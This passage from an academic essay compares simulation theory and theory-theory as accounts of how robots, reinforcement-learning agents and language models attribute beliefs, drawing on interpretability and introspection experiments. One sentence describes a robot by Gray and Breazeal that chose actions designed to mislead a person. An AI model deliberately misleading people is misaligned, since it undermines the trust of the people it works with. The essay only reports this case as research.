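None of these designs can separate simulation from a theory that others are like oneself, because even a clear egocentric error would fit both. Researchers could try using a habit that people don't know they have, as Stich and Nichols did with Langer's lottery tickets. They would hand tickets to half the participants and let the other half choose theirs. Before thinking about selling their own tickets, participants would predict what price a chatbot would ask for a ticket that its user had got in the same way. Participants who use their own decision-making to make the prediction should name a higher price if they chose their ticket. Those who consult a stored theory should not, since people who only hear about Langer's experiment don't seem to expect the difference. Researchers would still have to ask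 separately whether participants think the chatbot wants the money.

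## Whether machines attribute beliefs, and what their self-reports show

Suppose the delivery robot is now the observer. Anna leaves a trolley by the lift and goes to lunch. While she is away, the robot detects a caretaker pushing the trolley to the loading bay. When Anna returns, the robot clears the corridor to the lift because it predicts that she will look there. Has it represented her belief that the trolley is by the lift?

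If we extend what Gordon and Goldman say about people to machines, their accounts would set different standards for attributing beliefs. On Gordon's account, the robot must put itself in Anna's place and arrive at a state that is about her, can be wrong about her and guides how the robot treats her. It must also keep this state separate from its own record of where the trolley is. Goldman's account, unlike Gordon's, requires the concept of belief, because the robot must detect a state of its own, classify it as a belief and judge that Anna has a belief of the same kind.

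### Robots that look ahead

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings. The simulator runs alongside the ordinary control program and advises it:

1. A tracking system gives the simulator the current positions of the robot and the things around it.
2. The control program supplies a list of actions that the robot could take next.
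3. The simulator tries out each action and works out the consequences for the robot and for anything else that moves.
4. After testing the whole list, it recommends some actions or rules out dangerous ones.

In one experiment, a robot with a simulator had to travel along a corridor where five simpler robots were wandering. It updated its record of their positions every half second. It travelled a little further than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but the chance that another robot would come too close fell to zero.

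The robot anticipated the others without simulating them in Goldman's sense. It calculated their movements, as a computer calculates the weather, but didn't put itself in their place. It assumed that each would keep going in the same direction at the same speed unless something was in the way. This is a small theory of moving objects, not of minds. Winfield therefore classifies the experiment as a hybrid, in which the robot simulates itself and applies a theory to the others.

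Winfield also had two robots with simulators approach each other. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so they turned into each other's path and briefly kept getting in each other's way, as people do on pavements. Winfield takes this to demonstrate false beliefs. At most, though, each robot had a false belief about the other, without representing the other as having one.

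In another set of experiments, a robot intercepts a second robot, which stands in for a human, on its way to a dangerous spot. The first robot can call out "danger!" If the second replies that it has understood, the first changes the second's label from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and stops intervening. The label can be wrong and it guides behaviour, so it meets part of Gordon's standard. But the programmers decided what the label would do, and the robot doesn't assign it by putting itself in the other's place.

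In the experiment closest to simulation theory, one robot imitates another. It watches the other robot travel to a goal and uses its own simulator to find out which actions each possible goal would require. If the other robot goes round an obstacle although the direct path is open, the observer treats the detour as part of the goal and copies it. If the obstacle blocked the direct path, the observer goes straight to the end point.

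This is inverse planning done by simulation, and Winfield counts it as pure simulation. It comes close to Gordon's standard for goals, since the observer uses its own way of planning and assigns the result to the other robot. It does not meet Goldman's standard, because nothing in the observer detects a state and classifies it as a desire. It also doesn't involve false beliefs, for which a better case is a robot built by Gray and Breazeal that Winfield mentions. That robot simulated what a person would see of its actions and chose actions that would mislead her, so it had to distinguish what she could see from what it knew.

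### An agent that asks what it would have wanted

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues cite both Gordon and Goldman as inspiration in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used rewards and penalties to train software agents to play two-player games on a grid. Both players see the whole grid, but neither is told the other's goal.

Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game from the agent's position, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. The network then gives a probability for each possible move. The agent uses the same network to improve its guess:

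1. It observes the other player's move.
2. It runs its network from the other player's position, with its guess in the place where its own goal normally goes.
3. It adjusts the guess so that the network would have been more likely to make the observed move, usually ten times per turn.
4. It uses the improved guess to choose its own next move.

The agent computes f(s_self, z_self, z_other) when it acts and f(s_other, z_other, z_self) when it interprets the other player. Here s is the state of the game from a player's position, z is a player's goal, and z_other is the agent's guess at the other player's goal. The function f is the same in both cases, so the agent needs no separate model of the other player.

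In one game, each player has a favourite colour of coin. The players earn more by collecting coins of either favourite colour and lose by collecting the third colour. The agents learned to collect clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Three kinds of comparison agent did not, although two could predict the partner's next move about half the time. In a competitive game, the agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of their matches against the comparison agents. Across three games, they correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

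The agent makes something like Gordon's egocentric shift, because it runs its own decision-making from the other player's position. The guessed goal's position in the input marks it as the other player's, and no part of the agent classifies anything as a desire. For goals, the agent therefore fits Gordon's account well but does not meet Goldman's standard.

The third game shows why similarity matters. One player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through. An agent can use its own network to interpret its partner only if it has learned to play both roles. The agent's advantage over the comparison agents was smaller in this game.

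The agent does much worse with beliefs. Both players see the whole grid, so neither can be mistaken about where anything is. Neither knows the other's goal, but the agent ignores this. When it interprets its partner, it uses its own real goal as the partner's guess about that goal, as if the partner knew it. This is total projection. The agent would have to be able to set aside its knowledge of its own goal before it could represent its partner's ignorance, let alone a false belief.

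Other researchers took the theory-theorist's approach. Winfield describes *Machine Theory of Mind*, also from 2018, in which Rabinowitz and colleagues had one agent watch others and learn a separate model that predicts them. Work on inferring goals continues. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Raileanu and colleagues alongside newer methods that use inverse planning or infer an opponent's subgoals. Belief is easier to study in language models, because researchers can write stories in which a character believes something false.

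### How language models keep track of who believes what

Nobody designs a language model to simulate people or gives it a theory of them. Yet leading models match human performance on many tests of theory of mind, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). To find out how models do this, researchers study their activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each piece of text. They copy some activations from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another and check whether its answer changes.

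Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains. They used 80 stories the model had answered correctly and paired each with a second story that had different drinks and listed the characters in the opposite order.

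Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the question from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model gave the drink from the second story, such as tea, in all 80 cases. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. They conclude that in these earlier layers the model has identified only whether the answer is the first or the second drink, and that it then retrieves the drink itself from the story. They call this retrieval a lookback.

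The model first links each character to an object and its contents. If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another lookback brings information about Carla into the answer about Bob. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a story where Bob could see her into one where he could not, the model named the drink instead of answering "unknown".

A link between a character, an object and its contents looks a lot like Apperly and Butterfill's registration, so it may have the same limits. Researchers could test this with a character who is mistaken about identity rather than place. Prakash and colleagues relate the mechanism to how models track ordinary things, such as which drink is in which cup.

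In the jar and cup stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) covers false belief. Steele, Wen and Han gave several smaller models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that a model stores a colour in one part of its activations, and that another part works like a switch, selecting whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

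| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the part that controls the colour in answers about belief, and use it to change answers about reality | It worked about 90 per cent as well as on answers about belief |
| Copy the belief switch from a text about another object in another colour | The answer changed from the real colour to the believed one every time, and never to the other text's colour |
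| Use the belief switch on questions about reality, or the reverse | At most 28 per cent of the normal effect |
| Remove the belief switch from the model OLMo-2 | Correct answers about belief fell from 96 per cent to none |

The store for colours is thus not reserved for beliefs, and neither is the switch. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that when they identified the switch using hypothetical statements, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue", it also worked on statements about beliefs, the past and paintings. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part of the activations and 1 is full control, the average effect on other kinds of statement ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across models. Beliefs did not stand out from the other kinds.

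### A theory of belief or the reuse of facts

These results count against a separate store of beliefs, and they resemble Gordon's "as if" facts. The model treats what Anna believes like any other fact, except that it holds only in a certain context. When asked only the cup's colour, the models usually gave the real one, which fits Gordon's idea that facts come first. On Gordon's account, leaving a fact connected should take no extra mechanism. But Steele and colleagues also found a separate switch for reality, and when they removed it from OLMo-2, nearly all the model's correct answers about reality disappeared too.

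Reuse of this kind is also not enough for simulation, since a model stores what a painting depicts in the same way without simulating the painting. To show that a model simulates Anna, researchers would need evidence that it works out what she will *do* with the same process it uses to make its own decisions. Steele and colleagues say their tests do not cover predicting actions from beliefs.

Theory-theorists can point to how a belief gets into the store. Sometimes the text states the belief, and sometimes the model has to infer it from what a character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters an observer could see, the inferred belief changed in 99 per cent of cases in one model. Adding a sentence about who could see whom had almost no effect on stated beliefs. So the model behaves as if it knew that people believe what they see.

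Whether the model knows this tacitly depends on whether one component handles all such cases, which is the test Davies uses for reading aloud. Steele and colleagues have not located such a component. If someone found and disabled it, a theory-theorist should expect the model to fail whenever it has to infer a belief from what a character saw, but still report stated beliefs correctly.

The claim that models use the same machinery for beliefs as for other contexts has the same gap. The companion paper tested the shared switch only with stated beliefs, on models with about three billion parameters. Models of that size could not reliably infer beliefs from what a character had seen, whereas models with seven billion could. The shared machinery therefore stores and retrieves beliefs, but may not be involved in inferring them.

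*Mechanist* (2026) reports what looks like more specialised processing in Pythia-1B, a still smaller model. A few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, mattered specifically for questions involving belief. One helped the model report a belief that conflicted with a fact, and three others helped it retain the fact. This is compatible with a shared store, because a model could keep everything in one place and still have special parts for retrieving beliefs. Overall, the evidence suggests that models reuse their handling of facts and add something like a principle about seeing.

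### Why passing a false-belief test does not show mastery

A model can pass some of these tests by copying. Steele and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another thinks. When the text mentioned only one colour, the model could answer by repeating that word, and it scored 94 per cent. When the text mentioned both the believed and the real colour, the score fell to 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two at random.

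Better tests rule out copying, but a model's success can still be fragile. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies commonly found models somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but that this sensitivity broke down when researchers made minor changes to the stories. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' internal representations of a character's beliefs are also fragile, changing with irrelevant details of wording, while their representations of the story's facts are fairly stable.

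Fragile performance alone doesn't show that a model lacks the concept, since adults who have it still reached for the hidden tape. A more basic problem is that the tests cover only half of what mastering the concept requires. The text gives the model facts that the mistaken character lacks, so the model never has to consider that it might be wrong itself. It could answer every question about Maxi correctly without understanding that "believes" applies to itself in the same sense.

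A correct answer also doesn't show that the model uses the belief for anything else. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave models a colour and a sorting rule, for example, that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In one model, altering one part of the activations changed the reported colour every time without changing whom the model chose. Altering another part changed whom it chose every time, but changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. The two effects were less separate in a second model.

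That experiment did not involve beliefs, but if beliefs work the same way, a model could correctly say where Maxi thinks the chocolate is while relying on something else to predict where he will go. Researchers should therefore test both the belief the model attributes and the action it predicts, and check that changing the attributed belief changes the predicted action.

### When a model says "I believe"

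Self-reports may do little to test the half of mastery that false-belief tests leave out. Suppose Anna asks a language model whether it believes that the library is in Mill Street, and it answers, "Yes, I believe it is." The model may only be following Gordon's ascent routine, answering a question about the library and putting "I believe" in front. The answer is useful evidence of what the model is ready to assert, but it gives Anna no further evidence that the model has beliefs or has looked inside itself.

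A model that says "I believe" may not even be following the routine. People often write "I believe" to sound less certain, and a model can learn from their writing when the phrase usually appears. Whether or not it follows the routine, the ascription could be what Gordon calls uncomprehending.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for a self-report to show introspective awareness. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he tested.

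- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output.
- The model must register that it is in the state, and not just put the state directly into words.

A report produced by the ascent routine can meet the first three conditions. For example, "I believe the library is in Mill Street" may be accurate, and it may depend on the address the model has stored and not on the model's earlier answers. The fourth condition separates Goldman's account from Gordon's, and Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence that it is met.

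### Injecting a thought

In Lindsey's main experiment, the researchers recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust". They subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. They then told the model that they might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

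Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have detected it by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

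The ascent routine doesn't easily explain this, because answering a question about dust can't reveal that someone has just injected a thought about dust. The model must have responded in some way to its own activations, as Goldman's account requires.

But this is only part of what Goldman needs, because his introspective mechanism has to identify the *type* of state. The researchers had already told Claude to call the state a thought, so it only had to notice that something was unusual and name the content. A cruder process could do this. Something in the model might respond to unusual activity, and the injected pattern might then make "dust" the most likely word. Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised.

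The failures support this more modest reading. In one trial, the researchers injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that the ocean was calm. The concept influenced the model's answer, but the model did not recognise it as its own thought. When the researchers asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

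Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for later models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same method, with a prompt telling the model that half the trials will contain no injection.

### Whether it meant to say "bread"

A second experiment comes closer to testing what type of state the model was in. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They then wrote the answer themselves, for example "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If they had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect.

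Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it intended a word. Goldman could say that the model detects an intention. Gordon can explain the result too, because on his later account people report a state by reusing the process that would produce the corresponding remark. The injection makes "bread" the word that process would have produced, so the model accepts the word as its own without classifying anything as an intention.

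The model also invented reasons why bread had come to mind. A theory-theorist such as Carruthers would expect this, and it resembles Bem's finding that people explain their own actions much as observers do.

The two experiments also give some reason to doubt that there is a single introspective mechanism. The model was best at noticing concepts that the researchers injected about two thirds of the way through its layers. Injection had the most effect on whether the model claimed it had intended to say "bread" at a point just over halfway through, and didn't work at the later point. Lindsey infers that different self-reports rely on different mechanisms.

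### Self-knowledge by simulation

Lindsey also describes a dispute about whether models have privileged access to themselves. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicting themselves did better, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most.

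If Song and colleagues are right, the self-predictions work by something like simulation. A model can predict a similar model because the two run similar processes from similar starting points, which are Goldman's two conditions. Predicting itself is the easiest case, and the model doesn't have to introspect to do it. Goldman's account of how we understand others would then fit the models better than his account of how we know ourselves.

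The same explanation may cover reports of lasting preferences. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model could produce this description by considering which of two lotteries it would choose, much as Gordon imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself what to do.

In a clearer test, researchers would try to change a model's answers about the world separately from its answers about its beliefs. Using the methods of Steele and colleagues, they could find the part of the model's activations that controls its answer to "Where is the library?" and check whether the same part controls its answer to "Where do you believe the library is?" If it always does, Gordon's account is enough. But they might be able to make the model answer that it merely hoped or imagined that the library was in Mill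 Street, without changing its answers about the library. That result would favour Goldman, provided that the change affected a state that the model was reporting and not just its choice of verb.

Even that result would leave open whether the model understands that its own beliefs can be false. Researchers could test this with a version of the Smarties task. They could show the model the notice saying that the library has moved to Station Road, then ask where it would have said the library was before it read the notice. They should not ask it where the library is beforehand, because it could then read its earlier answer in the conversation. If the model said "Mill Street", called this a mistake and then treated its other old information with more caution, it would be applying to itself what it already says about Maxi.
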